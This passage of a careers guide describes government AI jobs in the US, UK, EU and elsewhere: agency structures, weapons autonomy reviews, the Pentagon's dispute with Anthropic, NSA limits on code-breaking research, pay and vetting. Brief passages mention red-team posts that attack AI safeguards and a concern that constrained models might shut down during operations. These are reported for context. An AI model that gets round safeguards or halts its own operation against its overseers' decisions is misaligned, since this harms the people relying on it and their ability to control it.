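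The CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies employ analysts who study foreign AI. The CIA created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center in 2021 partly for this work. NSPM-11 makes foreign AI, from chips to applications and government policy, a priority for intelligence collection and analysis. An analyst might estimate how many advanced chips a Chinese laboratory has, and must tell policymakers how uncertain the estimate is.

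Policy staff write the rules for the other four groups. Kirsten Davies, then the Pentagon's chief information officer and later nominated as national cyber director, signed procedures for AI-assisted software development on 31 August. The procedures took effect eight days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

The Pentagon's chief AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), does some of each of these kinds of work, except foreign analysis. It reported to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the department made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. According to a Congressional Research Service report, some analysts were concerned that the change would add bureaucracy. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*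 (2026) that this had let the office work much faster, though a serving deputy would be unlikely to criticize the change publicly.

In January 2026 Hegseth also placed the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, under the same under secretary, Emil Michael. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the lines between these offices were blurring and that he expected friction. By July the unit had cut its technology priorities from seven, one of which was AI, to three (Bennet, 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*). In October its director, Owen West, took leave and Travis Metz took over, reporting directly to Hegseth, according to a source quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*. Applicants should ask who the unit reports to now.

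West left to help set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon wants it operating by 1 October 2027, though creating a command of this kind requires an act of Congress. A memo obtained by Vincent set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the armed services on new career fields in robotics (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

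### Civilians, officers and contractors

Civilian officials, military officers and employees of outside organisations can all work on the same project. The outside organisations include companies and federally funded research and development centres (such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory), which universities or non-profits run for the government under long-term contracts.

| | Civilian employee | Military officer | Contractor or research-centre staff |
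|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Competitive or excepted service; the intelligence agencies mostly use the latter | Commission, with age, medical and fitness standards; the service assigns the job | The employer recruits and sets pay outside the civil service rules |
| Authority | Can sign contracts, set policy and approve tests, if delegated the power | Similar in staff posts, plus command of troops and weapons | Can build, test and advise, but not decide for the government |
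| Publishing | After official review | After official review; military law also punishes contempt towards senior leaders | Depends on the contract; often needs the sponsor's approval |
| Leaving | Can resign at short notice | May owe several years of service | Can resign at short notice |

Contractors have less authority than the table's other two groups but often more knowledge, because they stay on a subject while officers change posts every two or three years. An official formally makes the decision, but a contractor's test report can determine the outcome. Research centres usually offer the best chance of publishing because many of them produce studies for outside readers, though their staff on classified weapons projects may publish nothing.

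Beginners and people who want to keep another job also have routes in. In summer 2026 the Pentagon's Cyber Service Academy, a scholarship programme, hosted 24 scholars, and in July the Department of War's chief information officer opened applications for a paid cyber apprenticeship. NSPM-11 required the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government whom agencies could call on.

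### From the autonomous weapons rule to a decision

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main US rule on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets requirements but does not ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023).

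Nobody can test for "appropriate" judgement directly, so officials have to define it in measurable terms. Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks armoured vehicles by itself.

Staff first classify the weapon, using a flowchart that Breaking Defense describes as a full page of go/no-go decisions. If an operator chose each vehicle, the drone would count as semi-autonomous and would normally avoid the senior review. Because this drone selects its own targets, it needs approval before formal development begins from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group helps prepare the case.

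Next, testers write the criteria. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or to break off or get further instructions from the operator. For this drone, the team might specify that it attacks only inside a marked square five kilometres wide and stops after 20 minutes. The weapon must also work against an enemy who adapts, so the team adds jamming, decoys and civilian buses to the trials.

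The team then has to decide how many trials are enough. Suppose it will tolerate at most one wrong attack in 100. If the drone's true error rate were 1%, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 300 trials. So 300 clean trials would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. A limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials. The Army is unlikely to fly that many live tests, so most of the evidence would come from simulation, and an engineer would have to show that the simulated buses look enough like real ones to the drone's software.

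Before the military fields the drone, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. They look at the test results, the training and the legal review, and can reject the drone or approve it with limits on where commanders may use it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Significant software changes require more testing, which becomes expensive when a supplier updates its model every few months.

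The 2023 directive may have changed by the time a new employee arrives, so candidates may want to check for a newer version. NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that, the directive's first fixed schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, an article in the legal publication Just Security described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions.

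### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" could let the military put a commercial AI model in one. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later refused to agree to such use and sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

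After months of talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, winning one case and losing the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Anthropic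 said it was considering a further appeal, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic was also concerned about failure, since it thinks AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Testers could help assess both claims. But the department's argument better justifies ending its own purchases of Claude than forbidding a contractor to use it on unrelated civilian work, and the Pentagon has had less success in court with the broader ban. Testing could not settle the disagreement over surveillance, which was about what the government should be allowed to do.

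In June, before either ruling, NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. Where the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Waivers last at most a year, and agency heads must report each one to the White House. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connects these terms to the dispute. Contracting officers now have little room to accept a company's limits, even if they sympathise with them.

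### The NSA's request to pause code-breaking research

The NSA has influenced AI companies without a contract dispute or a public order. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency and CAISI that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

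VandeHei did not know whether every company had agreed. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report published a day later, cites two unnamed people who said all three had agreed. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government tried to control encryption in the 1990s and largely failed.

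The companies cooperated publicly with the government but did not defer to it entirely. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

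VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, and compares its role to a secret regulatory regime. He names no officials, so his account warrants some caution. If it is right, the agency's specialists have more practical influence over frontier companies than the Commerce Department's model testers do, even though Executive Order 14409 rules out a compulsory licence for new models. The companies need the NSA's expertise and may fear formal rules if they refuse to cooperate. Because this influence leaves almost no public record, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the agency uses it well.

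### Whether safety-minded people should take these jobs

People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about working for the agencies most likely to use it in war. The case for doing so depends on four claims:

1. The US military and intelligence agencies will use advanced AI whoever they hire.
2. Staff below the top can make that use safer or more dangerous.
3. Someone concerned about AI risks would do the job more carefully than whoever would otherwise get it.
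4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm the rest of the job contributes to.

NSPM-11 makes the first claim hard to dispute. The drone example supports the second, because the people who choose an error limit and design a simulation affect which weapons pass. The third is less certain, because a careful test engineer who has never read about AI risk may do equally good work. It is most plausible where specialists are scarce, as in testing language models. Most objections concern the fourth claim.

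Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons, and the privacy group EPIC thinks NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to civil liberties (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Some critics see the work itself as complicity, because a tester who approves a weapon shares responsibility for the people it kills, even if the test made it more accurate. Defenders reply that refusing the job doesn't stop the weapon and may leave it less accurate. That is a good reply if only outcomes matter, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks delegating killing to a machine is wrong in itself. Such a person should avoid weapons work, but could still analyse foreign AI or protect computer networks. A military officer can't count on that choice, because US rules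 recognise conscientious objection only to war in any form, not to one kind of weapon.

Another objection is that skilled people speed up an arms race. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. According to Air University, Hegseth said of the CDAO's work, "Speed wins; speed dominates," and told the office to measure how quickly it deploys AI. Rivals do pay attention, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines both the memorandum and the Anthropic dispute. The usual reply is that China will build military AI anyway. That is probably true, but American speed may still affect China's pace. A better reply is that the effect depends on the job. Helping companies protect their models from theft, as the NSA's AI Security Center does, makes it harder for a rival to catch up by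 stealing, while making a targeting system faster adds to the pressure on the other side. Even reliability testing has a downside, because leaders are more willing to field weapons that work.

Secrecy makes the argument difficult to check. An official who believes they are preventing harm can't show the evidence to friends who might disagree, and may hear mostly from colleagues who share their outlook. Some secrecy was justified in the cryptography case, but it also left the public no chance to question the timing. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can see classified work, but they can't examine every decision. Someone who takes such a job could occasionally ask a few cleared people outside their office to challenge their reasoning.

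The last objection is that a worried insider may have no effective way to raise concerns. Air University's account lists eliminating "naysayers" among Hegseth's means of advancing AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that NSPM-11 leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Officials who object too often may lose influence, and those who lose a clearance have little recourse.

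This is less serious in jobs that produce a record others must consider. If the Army's drone attacks a bus in a trial, the tester can put that in a report, and officials who still approve the weapon must do so knowing what happened. A buyer who dislikes a contract clause, or an operator who distrusts a tool, can usually tell only a supervisor. Anyone unsure how much disagreement an office will tolerate would be wise to start in a civilian or research-centre post, where they can resign within weeks if it tolerates none.

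## Government AI careers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and other states

Most people who work on AI for the British government are career officials. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to hire them on merit through fair and open competition. Britain has no equivalent of Schedule Policy/Career, the American category of officials whom agencies can dismiss at will.

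Special advisers are the main exception to hiring by competition. A minister picks them personally, with the prime minister's approval, and the government publishes their number and cost each year. They usually come from the minister's party or circle, so an AI researcher without those ties has a better chance of becoming an official who briefs the minister.

### Entering the British civil service

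Many UK policy officials are generalists. The Fast Stream, the main graduate scheme, moves its recruits through several posts, and officials often change subject every two or three years afterwards. Someone drafting AI policy may move on to work on water companies. These moves teach officials a lot about how Whitehall works, but an official dealing with an AI company may have been learning about AI for only six months.

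Specialists apply for specific vacancies in professions such as economics, law, or digital and data. Departments can pay technical specialists more than the ordinary scale for their grade because digital staff have a separate pay framework. UK AISI puts its research posts outside even that framework.

A UK national can apply for any civil service job. According to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules*, about 75% of posts are also open to Commonwealth citizens and nationals of the European Economic Area, while the rest require "special allegiance to the state". Under Civil Service Careers' *Nationality Requirements*, however, EU nationals generally need settled or pre-settled status, which Britain created for people who lived there before the end of 2020 and their families. A French policy analyst who moves to London in 2027 would therefore normally be ineligible. Irish citizens don't need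 this status, according to the Home Office's *What nationality do I need to be*.

Departments can make exceptions to the eligibility rules. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, mentions exemption certificates for roles that need someone who does not meet those rules. Under the government's *Annex C Flowchart for checking eligibility* (2021), that person receives a conditional five-year appointment, which the department can renew.

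### British vetting

Every new official goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, work history, criminal record and right to work. Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* estimates five to ten days for it. Three further levels matter for AI work:

- A Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) covers people who work near sites, material or public figures that terrorists might target.
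- Security Check (SC) clearance allows regular access to Secret material.
- Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular access to Top Secret material, and involves a long interview about the applicant's private life and finances.

Residence can be a bigger obstacle than nationality. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the first two levels of security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting (DV) usually requires at least ten. A foreign researcher with a visa and a job offer may therefore still be unable to do the classified part of the work.

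According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, the vetting agency aims to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. In 2022 it fell far short of both targets. The National Audit Office found that the agency finished only 7% of DV cases on time in April and 54% in November. For CTC and SC cases, the figures were 15% in September and 36% in November.

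The agency appears to have recovered. In *Defence*, a written answer from April, the minister Jarvis (2026) states that it "continues to meet its agreed KPIs", or performance targets. But Jarvis had been asked for the longest wait in the previous two years and declined to give it, saying that detailed figures could harm national security. The United States publishes far more about its waiting times. If the British targets haven't changed, most applicants for the highest clearance wait much less than the 243 days that American contractors averaged in mid-2026, but nobody outside government can tell how long the slowest 15% of cases take.

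### Pay and terms at UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations roles follow the ordinary nationality rules. The pay scale below comes from *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advertisement for researchers who attack the safeguards on AI models. The advertisement closed on 30 September 2026.

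| Level | Salary | Of which base salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The rest of the salary is a "technical allowance", which lets the institute pay far more than the normal civil service rate for the grade. At level 7, the allowance is almost half of the salary. The institute pays 28.97% of base salary into the employee's pension but nothing on the allowance, so a promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises the salary by at least £10,000 without increasing the employer's pension contribution.

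Applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. They may use AI to help with the application if every example is true and their own, whereas applicants to CAISI had to certify that they wrote their essays without AI. The institute strongly prefers applicants eligible for CTC clearance, and some posts require a higher level. The advertisement gives no contract length, so anyone planning to move country for a post should get the length in writing.

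In late November 2026 the careers page listed no open technical roles. CAISSI's page listed no openings that month either.

### Other British employers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, also employs generalists to write AI policy and engineers to build software for public services. Its policy posts are the easiest for existing civil servants to move into, since they can transfer from other departments.

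The regulators have more direct power over companies. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after users made sexualised images of real people with the site's Grok chatbot. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, including against companies that train AI on personal data. Staff at these two regulators aren't civil servants, so the civil service nationality rules don't apply to them. The rules do apply to staff at the Competition and Markets Authority, which is a government department.

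GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, hires only British citizens and generally requires Developed Vetting. The Ministry of Defence employs AI specialists as officials and members of the armed forces, and at its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It reserves many of these posts for UK nationals.

Some defence research takes place outside the civil service. The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026) advertised a post in a new Offensive Security Unit, part of the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. The unit designs and assesses AI-enabled attacks so that others can defend against them. The post offered a two-year contract at £45,505 to £51,465 and required eligibility for DV. Even a level 3 researcher at UK AISI would earn at least £13,500 more, often with much lighter vetting. A permanent research engineering post in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, paid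 £57,000 to £62,000 in autumn 2026, according to the Turing Institute.

### Five kinds of EU staff

The European Commission drafts and enforces EU law, and most of its AI jobs are in Brussels. Job security there depends much more on the type of contract than on the job title. EU Careers' *Contract types* sets out the main categories.

| Category | Length | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Permanent | Competition across the EU, then a post from the reserve list |
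| Temporary agent | Fixed term | The institution chooses someone for a specific post |
| Contract agent | Fixed term | Candidate database, tests and interviews |
| Seconded national expert | Limited secondment | An EU institution selects an official whom a member state is willing to lend |
| Trainee | Usually five months | The institution selects from applicants, mostly recent graduates |

Temporary agents do specialist or managerial work. Some staff in commissioners' private offices are also temporary agents, and their jobs last only as long as the commissioner's term, according to EU Training's *Temporary Agent*. These staff are the Commission's closest equivalent to political appointees below the commissioners.

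Becoming an EU official is extremely competitive. In early 2026 the EU opened its first general graduate competition in seven years, with tests running into 2027. By EU Careers' final count, 174,727 people applied for 1,490 places on the reserve list, or about 117 for each place. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, had expected up to 60,000 candidates and a success rate of about 3%. A place on the list doesn't guarantee a job, and only about 750 people are likely to get a permanent one.

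The EU also opened a competition for experienced AI and cybersecurity specialists, at a higher grade. Applications closed on 13 October 2026, and candidates have until 14 January 2027 to upload their documents, according to EU Careers' *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)*. Analysts cited by Euronews (2026) say the long gap between competitions pushed the institutions to rely on temporary and contract staff, who have less job security. The AI Office, for example, relies on such staff.

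### The AI Office as an employer

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Office has six units. The Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit do most of the enforcement, while the other four mostly support research and the use of AI in industry, health and public services.

Counts of the European Commission's AI Office staff differ. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the office has more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models in late July (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported an expansion by 38 people, which may include some of the same staff (*Brussels responds to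 explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The most useful figure is from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which reports 71 people across the two enforcement units, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027.

That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in the two units.

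The AI Office's 2027 posts are all for contract agents. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to register by 8 September. Technology specialists will build and run model evaluations and join lawyers on investigations. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a computer-based test. The Commission could reduce or cancel the recruitment because the EU had not yet settled the budget for it.

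Contract agents in the graduate-level group start on €4,449 a month with under five years' experience, €5,034 with five to 17 years, and €6,445 with 17 or more. Exceptional ability does not raise the starting rate. The rates come from the pay scale in force from July 2025 in Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), and the experience bands from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). Most people who move to Brussels for the job receive an extra 16%, and everyone pays a fairly low EU tax instead of national income tax.

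Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that recruitment took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The pool of candidates was already small because many European AI experts had moved to the United States or preferred London or Paris to Brussels. Informal pressure to balance nationalities narrowed it further. At least two of the office's staff had left for UK AISI that year.

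The hiring process can be slow. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months later in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What AI Office staff can require of a company

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers over providers of general-purpose models that neither CAISSI nor UK AISI has. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm WSGR's Data Advisor, lists them: the office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it.

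The office quickly used the first of these powers. On 24 August it sent providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models could pose "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

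In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urges the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Its signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. An office with a few dozen technical staff can't independently test many of a company's answers.

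Commission staff investigate and make recommendations, but political leaders are accountable for the result. The commissioners may weigh the evidence against the risk that a large fine on an American company would anger President Trump, who has already objected to EU antitrust fines. Technical specialists in Brussels have more legal power to demand information from companies than those in London, but are less certain what will result from their findings.

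Changes to the AI Act have also moved work between offices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the powers over general-purpose models. The law also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office therefore has more to do immediately, while national authorities have longer to prepare for much of their work.

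### Six other governments, and China

Several governments have placed their testing institutes outside the civil service, which changes who can apply. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The university employs the researchers, so a foreigner with a work pass can join. South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory whose staff are not civil servants. Korean ministries can hire foreigners too, except for work that involves national security or state secrets.

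Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body with its own staff. This matters to foreign applicants because Japan bars people without Japanese nationality from its national civil service examinations. In India, the IndiaAI Mission belongs to the electronics ministry but recruits many specialists on fixed-term contracts through a government-owned company. These specialists don't have to take the civil service examination, which most candidates can't take after the age of 32.

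Canada and Australia both place their AI safety institutes in their industry departments. The Canadian AI Safety Institute launched in November 2024, and Australia announced its institute in November 2025. When a Canadian department advertises a job to the public, qualified veterans get first preference, followed by citizens and permanent residents, then other applicants. An Australian agency must normally hire citizens, but its head can waive the rule.

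Australia is unusually open about vetting times. AGSVA (2026), the government's vetting agency, updates its averages during the year. Over the 12 months to late November 2026, a basic clearance averaged 21 days against a target of 20. The next level, which allows access to Secret material, averaged 70 days, which met the target but was up from 53 in the financial year that ended in June.

In China, the closest equivalent to an AI post at a regulator is at the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. Officials must be Chinese citizens and support the Communist Party's leadership, and most enter through a national examination. About 3.7 million people qualified to sit the November 2025 examination for some 38,000 central government posts, or around 98 candidates per post. State research institutes, such as the China Academy of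 Information and Communications Technology, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory do much of the technical testing and recruit separately. Little public information is available on pay or vetting for the sensitive posts, or on how often a technical finding changes a decision.

### How the systems compare

| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI, technical staff | EU AI Office, 2027 contract posts |
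|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to foreigners | Citizens only | Almost all nationalities | EU citizens only |
| Speed | 101 days on average across government in fiscal 2024; vetting can add months | No published average | Several months in 2025; the 2027 posts open through the year |
| Salary | Normally up to $197,200 | £65,000 to £145,000 | About €53,000 to €77,000 basic pay on entry |
| Protection from political change | Weak in the first year | Civil service status, but ministers set the budget | Independent of national elections, but contracts need renewal |

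Britain has an advantage in recruiting because UK AISI can consider nearly all of the world's machine-learning researchers, few of whom are British. The EU's AI Office must find EU citizens who speak two EU languages and are willing to live in Brussels. Singapore and South Korea can also recruit widely because they work through a university or laboratory. The drawback is that foreigners who can join an institute immediately may wait years to become eligible for the clearance that its most sensitive work requires.

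Hiring speed is the hardest point to compare because the three employers publish different information or none. The limited evidence suggests that the EU is slowest, but it consists mostly of complaints from 2025 and one very late appointment. Britain's vetting may be faster than America's, but the public has only the British government's word for that.

None of the three pays as much as a frontier AI company, where top technical staff receive seven-figure packages, according to Transformer. UK AISI comes closest for its most senior researchers, because its allowance can nearly double their base salary. The gap matters less to someone who would otherwise work at a university. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that people in almost any other sector would consider the AI Office's salaries good.

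The British and American institutes have both survived a change of governing party. A Conservative government founded UK AISI in 2023, and Labour kept it. It has now worked under three prime ministers with its main purpose largely intact. CAISSI, the American institute, changed more, with a new mission, two new names and a halt to some of its publications. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal foundation of the three, because the AI Act gives its tasks to the Commission and only another EU law can take them away. Its staff are less protected than its tasks, since a contract agent whose post disappears from the 2028 budget may have to leave even if the law is unchanged.

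### A German engineer's choice

Suppose a German machine-learning engineer with four years' experience wants a government job in December 2026. The engineer is single, speaks German and English, and has never lived in Britain or Belgium.

The EU's AI Office wants to recruit engineers. The European Commission (2026) lists Germany among the member states with too few staff and encourages Germans to apply, though it reserves no posts for them. Engineers who registered by 8 September could receive an invitation at any time in 2027. Those who missed the deadline can still join the EU's general database of contract staff, which is always open, and watch for the next call.

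The salary would be €4,449 a month plus the allowance for moving. According to Fusion for Energy, an EU body in Barcelona, a newcomer at that grade without a family takes home €3,899 there. Without Barcelona's 92.4% cost-of-living adjustment, that would be about €4,220 in Brussels.

In London, UK AISI might offer a level 4 post at £85,000. After tax, national insurance and the employee's pension contribution, that leaves roughly £4,900 a month at 2025/26 rates, or about €5,600 at €1.15 to the pound. The institute could sponsor a visa, but the engineer would normally have to live in Britain for two years before getting CTC or SC clearance, so would have to choose a post that required neither. In late November, the institute had no technical posts open.

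Berlin has the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, created in 2025, and DigitalService, a federally owned company that builds software for ministries. The Federal Office for Information Security in Bonn does much of Germany's technical work on AI security, so a job in Berlin would more likely involve policy or public services than testing frontier models. Under the public sector pay agreement, someone with this experience might earn about €5,500 a month, or around €3,400 after tax and social insurance. The engineer would need no visa, and the law would make dismissal difficult after a six-month probation.

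London pays the most of the three, and Berlin offers the most job security. A job in a Berlin ministry could also lead to a secondment in Brussels, on much better terms than a contract there. A seconded national expert keeps their home salary and can receive a daily allowance from the EU. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, lists this allowance at €180.65 in January 2026 before local adjustment, or about €5,400 over 30 days. With a Berlin salary, the engineer would receive about €8,800 a month, more than twice a new contract agent's take-home pay, though tax or an offset by the ministry could reduce this.

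The ministry would have to agree to the secondment, normally after at least a year's service, and the AI Office would have to want a national expert for the work. DigitalService staff might not qualify, because they work for a company rather than directly for a public administration. Seconded experts assist Commission officials and don't usually manage them.

If the AI Office offers a contract in 2027, the engineer should probably take it. Enforcement has only just begun, and as one of a few dozen technical staff, the engineer could help decide how the office tests models and what it accepts as proof that a company has fixed a fault. Without an offer, the engineer would do better to wait at the ministry, as long as they ask at the interview whether it lends staff to Brussels. London is worth reconsidering when UK AISI next advertises, particularly for someone willing to spend two years there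 on unclassified research.

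## How much influence a government post gives

An official's influence is the difference between what happens with that person in the post and what would have happened with the likely replacement. It can be harmful, and it is zero if the replacement would have done the same things. This is a stricter measure than a list of achievements. Dean Ball wrote most of the AI Action Plan, for example, but his influence was only the difference between that plan and the one another drafter would have produced.

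People who recommend government careers as a way to affect AI rely on five premises:

1. Government decisions change how AI develops or how people use it.
2. Staff affect those decisions.
3. This person would do the job better than the replacement.
4. The effect lasts.
5. The person can get into the post before the important decisions.

If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. A small chance of improving a very important decision may still be worth more than a certain effect on a minor one. But candidates should find out which premise is weakest in their own case. For instance, a specialist who already has a job offer can worry less about timing and more about who else applied.

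### Whether government decisions change AI

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Few governments have done anything as forceful about AI, so these export controls are a good test of how much effect a government can have.

The export controls changed who could buy which chips. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although the company's sales there almost tripled as demand for its chips grew everywhere.

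The effect on AI itself is harder to show. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025, after more than two years of controls. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the White House, admitted that smugglers still got chips into China. At that time DeepSeek could also have legally trained its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, argued that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to use.

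McGuire replied that officials had always expected the controls to hurt more over time, as the best models needed more and more chips. He also pointed out that Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage of computing power. McGuire has an obvious reason to defend the policy, but the companies' complaints are decent evidence that the controls slowed them down, though nobody can say with confidence by how much.

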